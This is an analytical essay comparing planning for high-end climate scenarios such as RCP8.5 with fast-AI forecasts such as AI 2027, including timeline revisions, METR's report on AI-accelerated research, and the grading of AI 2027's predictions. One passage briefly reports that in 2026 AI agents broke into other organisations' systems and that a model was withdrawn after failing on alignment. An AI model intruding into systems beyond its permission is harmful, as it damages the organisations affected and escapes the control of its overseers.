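A planner needs the combined probability of all futures at least as fast as the story. These form a speed band, which a planner can define with a milestone and a date, such as "AI can do all of a leading company's research by the end of 2027". Sarofim and colleagues do the equivalent for climate by asking how likely forcing is to pass 8.5 watts per square metre, whatever population or income levels lead to it.

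The safety team should choose its cutoff date based on how long its safeguards take to build. If they take two years, the team needs to estimate the chance that the scenario's AI arrives within two years. The date in AI 2027 isn't necessarily the right cutoff. It was Kokotajlo's mode, not his median, and Scott Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten that they kept it partly because changing it would have been annoying.

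### Coal supplies and the high end of emissions

In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi criticised one input to the high-emissions scenarios, the assumptions about coal. As Srikrishnan and colleagues summarise it, the plausibility of these scenarios depends on how much coal people can recover and how much of it they use. Estimates of the recoverable amount vary widely. The criticism is a good reason to think RCP8.5 less likely, but it doesn't provide a probability.

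Srikrishnan and colleagues calculated a full distribution of emissions. They built a small model of the world economy in which population and income affect each other. Energy comes from four kinds of technology: (1) pre-industrial, (2) coal, (3) oil and gas, and (4) renewables and nuclear. They fitted the model to data from 1820 to 2019 and to expert assessments of population, growth and emissions. They excluded every combination of settings under which the economy would use more fossil fuel than the ground could supply, and repeated the analysis with low, middle and high estimates of that supply.

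With the middle estimate of the coal supply, median CO2 emissions from 2020 to 2100 are 2,200 billion tonnes, with a 90% range of 1,500 to 3,000. The low estimate reduces the top of the range to 2,600 and the high estimate raises it to 3,400, while the median changes by at most 200. The coal supply therefore affects the high end more than the median. In SSP5-8.5, emissions over the same period are about 7,700 billion tonnes, more than twice the 3,400 reached with the high estimate.

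The gap is large, but the model also does not easily produce high emissions. When Srikrishnan and colleagues fitted it only to data up to 1899 and projected the next 120 years, it missed the rapid growth in emissions after 2000. When they used only data from 1950 onwards, its projected emissions for the end of the century were higher. The model's structure also rules out a return to coal after cleaner energy has spread, as well as any acceleration of economic growth through automation, so its estimate of how likely SSP5-8.5 is holds only if neither happens.

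### Ten million outcomes for radiative forcing

The same emissions could lead to different levels of forcing, because the climate's response is uncertain too. Sarofim and colleagues started with 10,000 equally probable emissions paths that other researchers had built from experts' forecasts of population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output. They ran each path through a simple climate model with 1,001 different settings, all consistent with past observations. This gave them about ten million equally likely outcomes, so they could find the probability of passing any level of forcing by counting the outcomes that passed it.

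| Forcing above | In 2100 | In 2150 | In 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 watts per square metre | 0.5% | 7% | 20% |
| 7.0 watts per square metre | 7% | 22% | 32% |
| 6.0 watts per square metre | 25% | 37% | 43% |

The median radiative forcing for 2100 is 5.1 watts per square metre. The calculated chance of exceeding 8.5 in that year is about 0.5%, compared with the 10% that a reader might have taken from the 2007 literature.

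The chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5's *emissions* in 2100 is even smaller, at 3 in 10,000. Forcing can pass 8.5 with lower emissions if, for example, the land and oceans absorb less CO2 than expected. Proving that people will never burn that much coal would therefore rule out the scenario's emissions but leave most of the small probability of reaching its forcing. AI forecasters can similarly underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes by varying only one input, such as the growth of the time horizon. Each further source of uncertainty usually makes both very high and very low outcomes more likely.

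Sarofim and colleagues recommend some scepticism about the extremes, since the emissions paths depend mainly on expert judgement. They cite a statistical forecast by Liu and Raftery that has nearly the same 95th percentile for emissions in 2100 as theirs, but a median almost twice as high. Their climate model also leaves out greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost. The true chance for 2100 could well be a few times higher or lower than 0.5%, but it seems unlikely to be as high as 10%.

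Estimates of this chance have fallen sharply. About fifteen years earlier, another team put a 5% chance on forcing above roughly 11.6 watts per square metre, which implies at least a 10% chance of exceeding 8.5. Sarofim and colleagues attribute most of the fall to lower expected emissions, as technology improved and governments acted. The old estimate may have been reasonable at the time. The probability of a high-end scenario depends partly on what people do about it, so planners can't keep using the same estimate.

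### AI timelines and how they moved

AI forecasters run simulations as well, but they have no two-century record to fit them to, and they adjust the results by judgement. They also forecast different events. The AI Futures Project uses three main milestones:

- An *automated coder* is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
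- With a *superhuman AI researcher*, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Kokotajlo's median for the last of these was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 from the end of 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's record of its forecasts, both then pushed their medians later until January 2026. Lifland's reasons included corrections to the old timelines model and the first results from its successor.

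The forecasts changed direction again in April 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again.

Other forecasters expected a longer wait. In Forethought, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. But forecasts had generally been getting shorter. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the average forecast for human-level AI fell from about 50 years away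 to about five over a five-year period.

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the forecasts had moved in the right direction but didn't go as far.

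| Date of estimate | Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Top-expert-dominating AI | Median 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Top-expert-dominating AI | Median 2031 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Top-expert-dominating AI | Median December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Top-expert-dominating AI | Median January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
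| 2026, before METR's report | Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

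### How much the November revision is worth

Lifland and colleagues estimate that, if METR is right, AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model had been wrong and began looking for the reason, although people who make many forecasts should expect a 4% event now and then.

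Several methods gave new dates for the superhuman AI researcher. Simple extensions of recent trends put it between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Another method used only the model's simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and gave a median date of February 2027. The median moved later when those futures also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. February 2027 seems to me the least trustworthy of these dates, because it comes from a small share of the simulations of a model that had just failed.

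METR's evidence is also hard to check. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues note that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A pace of 1.3 times the historical rate would remove much of the case for 2027.

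However, people who expected slow progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen within six months took six to eighteen months. This period is too short to show who is right about 2040, but the results make fast forecasts harder to dismiss.

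### Who still judges fast progress unlikely

If "fast" means a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors no longer think it unlikely, provided nobody deliberately slows down. Thezvi considers it slightly less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline rather than just a possibility. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster progress within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

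The field has changed its views less than its best-known forecasters have. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the consensus among people who worry about these risks is still that the most extreme ones are a few years away, rather than a few months. The magazine also quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report leaves out too much. It describes the AI safety community as a small world, and the people who changed their minds in November were mostly reacting to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

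Ord's distribution is the clearest example of a forecast in which very fast progress is unlikely. It gives transformative AI about a 10% chance within three years and 20% within five. The safety team's estimate of 10% within two years is therefore a little higher than Ord's distribution implies for the same period, although he wrote before METR's report and chose a more demanding milestone.

A team that can't decide which forecaster to believe can give each one a weight. Ord suggests that combining the distributions of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who disagree widely, would be a reasonable approach. Suppose the team gives Lifland and colleagues a 20% chance of being right, and takes 50%, the middle of their range, as the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. The team's overall probability is then at least 10% (0.2 × 0.5), even if every other forecaster's probability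 is zero.

### No-policy and current-policy probabilities

All of these probabilities depend on what governments and companies do. Climate modellers long used baselines that assumed no climate policy, whereas Srikrishnan and colleagues assume that current policies continue. They see almost no chance of policies staying the same until 2100, so their median of 2,200 billion tonnes describes a future they don't expect. The experts behind Sarofim and colleagues' emissions paths did take likely future policies into account.

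Sarofim and colleagues nevertheless have the higher median, at about 2,500 billion tonnes of CO2. (Their paper gives the unit as carbon, but the number is consistent with their other figures only if it is CO2.) The two models differ in so many other ways that we can't infer the effect of policy from this comparison. Liu and Raftery's forecasts are more informative because both come from one model, with different policy assumptions. Their median for 2015 to 2100 is 2,100 billion tonnes if countries keep their climate pledges and continue to cut emissions afterwards, and much higher without that assumption.

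AI forecasters were less careful about this until recently. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit that they had implied their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, though some of them had assumed there would be none. In August 2026 they settled on forecasting the fastest technically feasible pace, so the table's dates from before and after that change aren't strictly comparable.

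Developers weren't going quite that fast. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in summer and autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. thezvi's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI also pulled a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed on alignment, meaning it didn't reliably behave as intended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading companies to slow down voluntarily. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. By early December, Amodei had published a second essay on what legislation should contain, summarised in thezvi's *AI #197*.

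The pauses had a limited effect on progress. The Indian Express, citing METR's report, lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. But the events of 2026 make a longer slowdown easier to imagine, and the November forecasts assume there won't be one. If a planner sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown strong enough to delay top-expert-dominating AI past 2027, Lifland and colleagues' range of 35% to 65% falls to roughly 23% to 43%.

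The length of the delay matters too. Suppose a model gives fast systems a 10% chance of arriving within one year, 30% within two, 45% within three and 55% within four, as long as nobody slows down. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that a pause starting soon delays companies by exactly one year. If the pause happens, the chance of arrival within two years falls from 30% to 10%, which was the chance of arrival within one year without a pause.

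| Chance of arrival | Nobody slows down | 40% chance of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 10% | 6% |
| Within two years | 30% | 22% |
| Within four years | 55% | 51% |

The delay lowers the two-year probability by about a quarter but the four-year probability by less than a tenth. A high-end scenario is therefore more sensitive to policy than the median. The effect could be even larger, because companies and governments are more likely to slow down when progress is alarmingly fast. If the chance of a pause is 60% in futures where fast systems would otherwise arrive within two years, the two-year probability falls to 18%.

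The safety team should use the figure that allows for a slowdown when it decides what to have ready, because its deadline depends on what companies and governments actually do. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the 30% figure, which assumes no slowdown. The lower figure already factors in the chance that the government will act, so it would make the government's own action seem less necessary.

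## Checking a climate scenario against cumulative emissions

Once a high-end scenario is a few years old, planners can compare it with what has happened since. Climate researchers did this for RCP8.5 in 2020 and found that the world's total CO2 emissions over the previous fifteen years had matched the scenario's almost exactly. Some took this as a reason to keep planning with RCP8.5, while others thought two mistakes in the scenario had happened to cancel out. Planners who test a fast AI scenario against a running total, such as the computing power used so far, could likewise disagree about whether a match supports the scenario or comes from errors that cancel out.

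### Why total emissions matter

Much of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so the climate depends more on total emissions to date than on emissions in any one year. Warming is roughly proportional to this total. The IPCC's central estimate, from 2021, is about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. Warming is roughly proportional because two effects nearly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, but the land and oceans also absorb a shrinking share of emissions, so more of each tonne stays in the air.

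Two paths with the same total therefore lead to similar warming. Suppose one world emits 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year for twenty years and then stops, while another emits 20 billion tonnes a year for forty years. Both emit 800 billion tonnes and end up about 0.36°C warmer. *Evaluating multiple emission pathways for fixed cumulative carbon dioxide emissions* applies the idea to the whole century. In its scenarios, countries start cutting emissions in 2020, 2025, 2030, 2040 or 2050. The paths in each set add up to the same amount, such as 1,500 billion tonnes for a 2°C target, so cuts that start later have to be steeper.

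If emissions hold steady at 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, the climate keeps warming by roughly 0.18°C every decade. According to the simulations in *Cumulative carbon as a policy framework for achieving climate stabilization*, even holding the concentration of CO2 in the air constant takes dramatic cuts in emissions, because the land and oceans soon absorb less.

Cumulative emissions are a sensible check on a scenario. RCP8.5 emits about 7,300 billion tonnes of CO2 over the century, and RCP4.5, the second lowest of the four standard pathways, emits about 3,000 billion. By the IPCC's central estimate, the difference would add about 1.9°C of warming. *Climate Models Scenarios Projections*, a chapter of the US government's *Climate Science Special Report*, identifies cumulative emissions and the climate's sensitivity to them as the main influences on climate change, but only "beyond the next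 few decades".

### The 1% match

The dispute began with a comment that Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters published in *Nature* in 2020. They repeated Hausfather's complaint about the label "business as usual", according to a briefing on the exchange by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021). They expected current policies to lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, not the roughly 5°C projected under RCP8.5.

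In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2020), Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy added up the world's CO2 emissions from 2005, the year the RCP projections begin, and compared the total with each pathway. By 2020, RCP8.5 was within 1% of the recorded total. The next closest was RCP2.6, which was 7.4% too low.

They then extended the comparison to 2030 and 2050. For future energy emissions they used two projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), one for current policies and one that also counts policies governments have announced. To these they added estimates of emissions from industry and from land-use change, which is mostly the clearing of forests. The results for current policies, in billions of tonnes of CO2 since 2005, were:

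| Total up to | RCP8.5 | RCP4.5 | Gap between the two pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 77 too high | 88 too low | 165 |
| 2050 | 235 too high | 386 too low | 620 |

RCP8.5 is closer in both years, though only narrowly in 2030. Schwalm and colleagues concluded that it was the best match to mid-century under both current and stated policies. In their institute's announcement, *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* (Woodwell Climate Research Center), they argue that using any other pathway to describe the previous fifteen years "assumes a level of mitigation that did not occur". They also point out that most decisions don't look as far ahead as 2100. The pandemic made little difference to their result, since restrictions lasting to the end of 2020 would have lowered cumulative emissions since 2005 by less than 1%.

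There is a tension in their case. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium reports that they rejected attaching likelihoods to scenarios because nobody can quantify them and a scenario is a planning tool. If a scenario is only a tool, it doesn't need to be likely, yet they called emissions above RCP8.5's highly plausible. They cited a 2018 paper by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus that put a 35% chance on emissions exceeding RCP8.5's by the end of the century. That estimate now looks too high. Sarofim and colleagues put the chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5's emissions well below 1%, whether they count emissions in 2100 or the total from 2020.

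### Offsetting errors

Hausfather and Peters replied in PNAS that RCP8.5 matched the record only because two errors cancelled out. Its emissions from fossil fuels were too high, and its emissions from land use were too low.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scenario has 36 units of emissions a year from fossil fuels and 3 from land use, while actual emissions are 34 from fossil fuels and 5 from land use. Both come to 39 units a year, so after fifteen years both cumulative totals are 585. The totals match even though the scenario's fossil emissions are 6% too high and its land-use emissions are 40% too low.

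The errors don't stay in balance, because only the fossil part has much room to grow. In RCP8.5, fossil emissions rise for the rest of the century as coal use multiplies, while land-use emissions decline. Suppose that after year 15 the scenario's fossil emissions grow by 2% a year, and everything else stays as it was:

| Year | Emissions that year: scenario | Emissions that year: actual | Scenario too high by | Total so far: scenario | Total so far: actual | Scenario too high by |
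|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 39 | 39 | 0% | 585 | 585 | 0% |
| 20 | 43 | 39 | 10% | 791 | 780 | 1% |
| 25 | 47 | 39 | 20% | 1,017 | 975 | 4% |
| 45 | 68 | 39 | 75% | 2,165 | 1,755 | 23% |

In year 20 the scenario would still pass a test that allows a 2% error in the total, although its yearly emissions are already 10% too high. Someone who had looked at fossil emissions separately would have found an error in year 1.

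Hausfather and Peters also criticised the projections to 2030 and 2050. Schwalm and colleagues had assumed that land-use emissions would increase, whereas the RCPs and the newer SSP scenarios all have them falling. Hausfather and Peters found that, without that assumption, both IEA projections were closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 than to RCP8.5 in 2030 and 2050. When they applied the original method to the SSP scenarios, two medium ones, SSP2-4.5 and SSP4-6.0, matched near-term cumulative emissions much better than SSP5-8.5.

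The ranking for 2050 in the first table could easily change. If the projected total were about 75 billion tonnes lower, or 2.5 billion tonnes a year over the thirty years from 2020, RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 would be equally far from it. The uncertainty in land-use emissions is larger than that. LMU Munich's *Scientists highlight mismatch in land-use emissions estimates* (2025) describes a gap of 7 billion tonnes a year between national inventories and global models, which define human-caused changes differently. The gap doesn't undo the 1% match, since a careful comparison uses the same definition on both sides. But over fifteen years it comes to 105 billion tonnes, or 18% of a total of 585 billion, so agreement to within 1% is much less impressive than it sounds.

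The two kinds of emissions also affect the climate differently. People who clear and farm land also release methane and nitrous oxide, which add to warming, while people who burn fossil fuels also release particles that cool the planet. *Are the impacts of land use on warming underestimated in climate policy?* (2017) finds that a tonne of CO2 from land use therefore comes with about twice as much warming as a tonne from other sources. If each unit from land use counts double in the invented example, the scenario's total is 42 a year and the real total is 44. The scenario with too much fossil fuel would then slightly understate the warming so far. This ratio will change, because the cooling particles disappear quickly when countries clean up their air.

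Hausfather and Peters were right about the errors, which make the match much weaker evidence for RCP8.5's account of energy use. The errors weaken less the narrower claim that total CO2 emissions since 2005 were about what RCP8.5 assumed. A modeller who needs only that total can still use RCP8.5's figure.

### Missing feedbacks

Schwalm and colleagues based their final reply on that narrower claim. They argued that the amount of CO2 in the atmosphere matters most, whatever its source, and that RCP8.5 was also the closest match to the measured concentration. They also noted that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when projected to.

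Their main argument for the decades ahead was about carbon-cycle feedbacks, in which warming causes land or oceans to release carbon or absorb less of it. Frozen soils, for example, release CO2 and methane when they thaw. None of the climate models in the IPCC's 2013–14 assessment included this thawing, according to Carbon Brief's *How carbon cycle feedbacks could make global warming worse*. Skeptical Science adds that a shortage of nutrients may limit future plant growth and turn the land from a net absorber of carbon into a source. If these feedbacks are strong, greenhouse gas concentrations could reach RCP8.5 levels even if people emit less than the scenario assumes.

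The argument makes sense for climate modellers, who mostly use RCP8.5 only as a set of greenhouse gas concentrations. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, makes a similar point. But the argument doesn't support RCP8.5 as a description of what people will burn. A government that used RCP8.5 to plan for coal demand would be misled even if the scenario's temperature projections turned out right.

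Feedbacks give Schwalm and colleagues a reasonable case for mid-century but a poor one for 2100. *The impact of the permafrost carbon feedback on global climate* estimates that thawing soils would release 27 to 100 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100 under RCP4.5, or roughly 100 to 370 billion tonnes of CO2. Only part of this would come out by 2050, but a change of 75 billion tonnes is enough to reverse the ranking for that year, so a strong feedback could put RCP8.5 first again. By 2100, RCP8.5 is 4,300 billion tonnes above RCP4.5, and even the top of the range would close less than a tenth of that gap. Other feedbacks would add to this, but they would have to be very large to close the rest.

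### Why a fifteen-year total separates the pathways poorly

In the original test, the pathway with the highest emissions came closest to the record for 2005 to 2020, and RCP2.6 came second, ahead of RCP4.5 and RCP6.0. It did so even though it assumes the most drastic cuts of the four pathways and, by the end of the century, requires people to remove more CO2 from the air than they emit. The ranking reflects small differences in how four modelling teams represented the near term, before their pathways diverged, so it doesn't show whether the world was on course for the highest or the lowest emissions.

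A later test of the same kind favoured a very different pathway. According to the Wikipedia article *Representative Concentration Pathway*, a 2021 paper kept only projections whose cumulative emissions agreed with the record to within 0.1% or 0.3%, and found RCP3.4 the most plausible. RCP3.4 lies between RCP2.6 and RCP4.5, with warming of 2.0–2.4°C by 2100. Since the two tests favoured pathways this far apart, the result must depend heavily on details such as which emissions the researchers counted and which scenarios they included.

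The pathways' effects on temperature also take decades to separate. By 2030, the gap in cumulative emissions between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 is 165 billion tonnes of CO2, which makes a difference of about 0.07°C at the IPCC's central estimate. The difference grows to about 0.3°C by 2050 and 1.9°C by 2100. These figures cover CO2 alone. For comparison, *Climate Models Scenarios Projections* gives a range of 0.3–0.7°C for warming over two decades and attributes most of that range to natural variation. Cal-Adapt's *Scenario uncertainty*, written for planners in California, states that different pathways give nearly identical projections until about 2040.

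RCP8.5 fits well over the period Schwalm and colleagues chose partly because all the pathways fit fairly well then. Their advice is therefore safe for a planner whose horizon is 2035 or 2040, but less important, because a medium pathway would have given almost the same temperatures. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium calls the two sides largely complementary. It accepts RCP8.5 for planning to mid-century but thinks people should call it a high-emissions scenario instead of business as usual. That settles the dispute about wording fairly, but the 1% match gives hardly any reason to prefer RCP8.5 to a medium pathway, even before 2050. The possible feedbacks and a wish to be cautious are better reasons.

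### Emissions since 2020

The period after 2020 is a harder test because emissions keep climbing in RCP8.5. According to Schwalm and colleagues, the scenario's cumulative emissions were within 1%, or about 6 billion tonnes, of the recorded total in 2020, but would be 77 billion tonnes above their current-policies projection by 2030. The scenario's annual emissions would therefore average 7 to 8 billion tonnes above that projection during the 2020s.

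Even the projection was on the high side. It came from the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, which the agency dropped in 2020, saying it was "difficult to imagine" such a path in the circumstances. Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* explains that the agency has since brought the scenario back under heavy pressure from the United States, which provides 14% of its budget. The IEA's other version of current policies, the Stated Policies Scenario, generally has lower emissions, so the result of a comparison with "current policies" can depend on which version a researcher picks.

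Global emissions have generally followed a middle-of-the-road scenario over the past few decades, according to E&E News' *The worst case climate scenario is gone*. This is compatible with the 1% match, since a middle path and a high one had similar totals for most of that time. Hausfather and colleagues think the rapid growth in coal use during the 2000s misled people about the long-term trend. Riahi and colleagues recalibrated RCP8.5 to data from 2005, during that boom, which may be one reason its early years looked so accurate.

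Slower growth now means that emissions would have to be higher later to match the highest scenario, SSP5-8.5. LMU's comparison implies fossil emissions of about 35 billion tonnes a year, or around 40 billion including land use. Under SSP5-8.5, the world emits about 7,700 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2100, an average of 96 billion a year. If emissions stayed at 40 billion a year for the first five years, they would have to average 100 billion over the remaining 75 to reach the same total. After twenty years at 40 billion, the required average would be 115 billion, nearly three times the current rate. The first five flat years would make little difference to the total since 2005, but each one would raise the average required for the remaining years.

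### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares the parts of a scenario as well as their sum. Modelling teams that produce emissions scenarios now do this routinely. The IAM Consortium's *Historical Vetting|Emissions|CO2|AFOLU|Land*, one of the criteria for judging new scenarios, checks CO2 from land use separately, so that too much coal can't hide too little deforestation in the total. In 2020 the same check would have flagged RCP8.5 for both too little deforestation and too much coal.

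The test also has to include emission rates. Cumulative emissions determine the warming, but yearly emissions show much sooner whether the world is still on the pathway. A recession or a pandemic can push a single year well off the trend, so the test should use average growth over perhaps five or ten years. It should also cover every pathway a planner might use. The pathway with the deepest cuts was the next best match after RCP8.5, so the 1% error is weaker support for RCP8.5 than it seems.

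The planner's horizon determines how useful a good match is. A city replacing drains that will wear out by 2040 will get almost the same temperatures from RCP8.5 and RCP4.5. The scenario matters much more to a city building a sea wall to last until 2100, but the match from 2005 to 2020 is very little help in choosing one, because those fifteen years account for only about 8% of the CO2 emitted this century under RCP8.5.

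## Checking a fast AI scenario against progress so far

AI 2027 contains enough dated numbers for people to check it while the story is still running. In February 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues estimated in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed during 2025 at about 65% of the speed in the story. By August they had raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. A safety team can't reliably update the scenario by moving every date back in proportion, because the average combines measures that kept up with the story and one that hardly moved, and because the delay so far is a poor guide to the delay still to come.

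### Why AI has no equivalent of cumulative CO2

AI has running totals too, but none tracks what AI systems can do as closely as total CO2 emissions track warming.

The simplest measure is training compute, the number of calculations used to train AI models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI analysis finding that the world's computing capacity for AI doubles every seven months. At that rate, half of the capacity is less than seven months old, so the total mostly reflects the past year, whereas cumulative emissions reflect decades of history.

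Compute is also a poor guide to capability. The AI Futures Project guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company did a substantially larger training run in 2025 than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. Yet the best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, rose from 35% to 82% over the year, according to Epoch AI.

Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it accounts for better methods. If a new training method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled, and the same chips provide three times as much effective compute. Effective compute follows capability closely, but only because researchers define it that way. They have to choose a test of capability before they can calculate it, whereas climate researchers can count emissions without measuring the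 temperature.

A forecast can wrongly appear to be on track if only some of its assumptions are checked. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would reach human level was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power they would get for the money. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, and researchers later found that efficiency improves much faster on harder tasks.

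Research effort, the total work that goes into improving AI, is harder to add up. Once AI systems do some of the work, someone has to convert their share into hours of human work. That requires knowing how much AI speeds up research, which is the main thing in dispute.

Revenue is much easier to count. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies set aside for customers. In a survey at the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI reports that their median forecasts were close on four of the five benchmarks. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the companies reached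 $30.4 billion, nearly twice as much. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

A pace ratio is the time it took to reach some level in the scenario, divided by the time it took in reality. When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June, after two or three months, while OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months. Lifland puts the ratio at 44%.

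The February grading covered predictions up to the end of 2025. These are the main results, including two ratios that Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed later in comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts:

| Measure | In AI 2027 | In the world | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test on real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon | Two versions of the predicted path | One set of measurements | 104% or 66% |
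| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | 1.9-fold by the end of 2026 | At the end of 2025, about what the story assumed for its start | 17% |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Large uncertainty about the biggest training run | Mostly on pace |

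The two figures for the time horizon compare the same measurements with different predicted paths. The graph that the AI Futures Project originally published contained an error and showed faster progress than its model implied. Actual progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace of a typical model path that matched the story's dates. Planners can't judge whether a scenario is on schedule until its predicted path is settled.

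The result for SWE-bench Verified looks worse than it should. Epoch AI has run many models on it, and between them they have solved only 87% of the problems. The predicted score of 85% was close to the highest anyone could have expected, so missing it doesn't show that general coding ability was improving at a fifth of the expected rate.

The overall score also depends on how the graders averaged the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the AI Futures Project first averaged within each category to keep computing power from dominating, and got 58% to 66%. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The Project sensibly prefers the lower figures, because its forecasters are mostly unsure how capable AI will be for a given amount of compute, and a correct prediction of compute does little to settle that.

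The August figure of 70–90% isn't directly comparable with February's 65%, because the AI Futures Project had changed what it graded. It had dropped its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, and had begun to grade AI's effect on research inside companies separately from its effect outside them. The largest miss in August was on public concern about AI, which hadn't risen in the survey the graders had chosen. That miss lowers the average, but lower public concern than predicted doesn't make companies build AI more slowly.

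### Offsetting errors in the average

Like RCP8.5's emissions total, the AI 2027 average can hide errors that offset each other. In the February grading, revenue and valuation had a combined figure of 80%. If that is a simple average and valuation was at 44%, revenue was at about 116%. By spring, according to Lifland's comments on Second Thoughts, revenue was further ahead and valuation was roughly on trend.

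The 17% is more important because it refers to uplift, the effect of AI on the speed of AI research. An uplift of 1.5 means research goes 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. Second Thoughts argued that uplift is the most important part of the forecast, because AI 2027 depends on AI systems speeding up their own development. If uplift had really been growing at 17% of the predicted pace, the overall 65% would have been badly misleading.

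Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. He and Lifland had overestimated how much AI was helping in April 2025, before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. They then compared their new, lower estimate for the end of the period with the old, higher one for the beginning. (Lifland's reply describes the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which would make it 83%. The grading says uplift was far behind, so he probably meant 17% of the predicted pace.)

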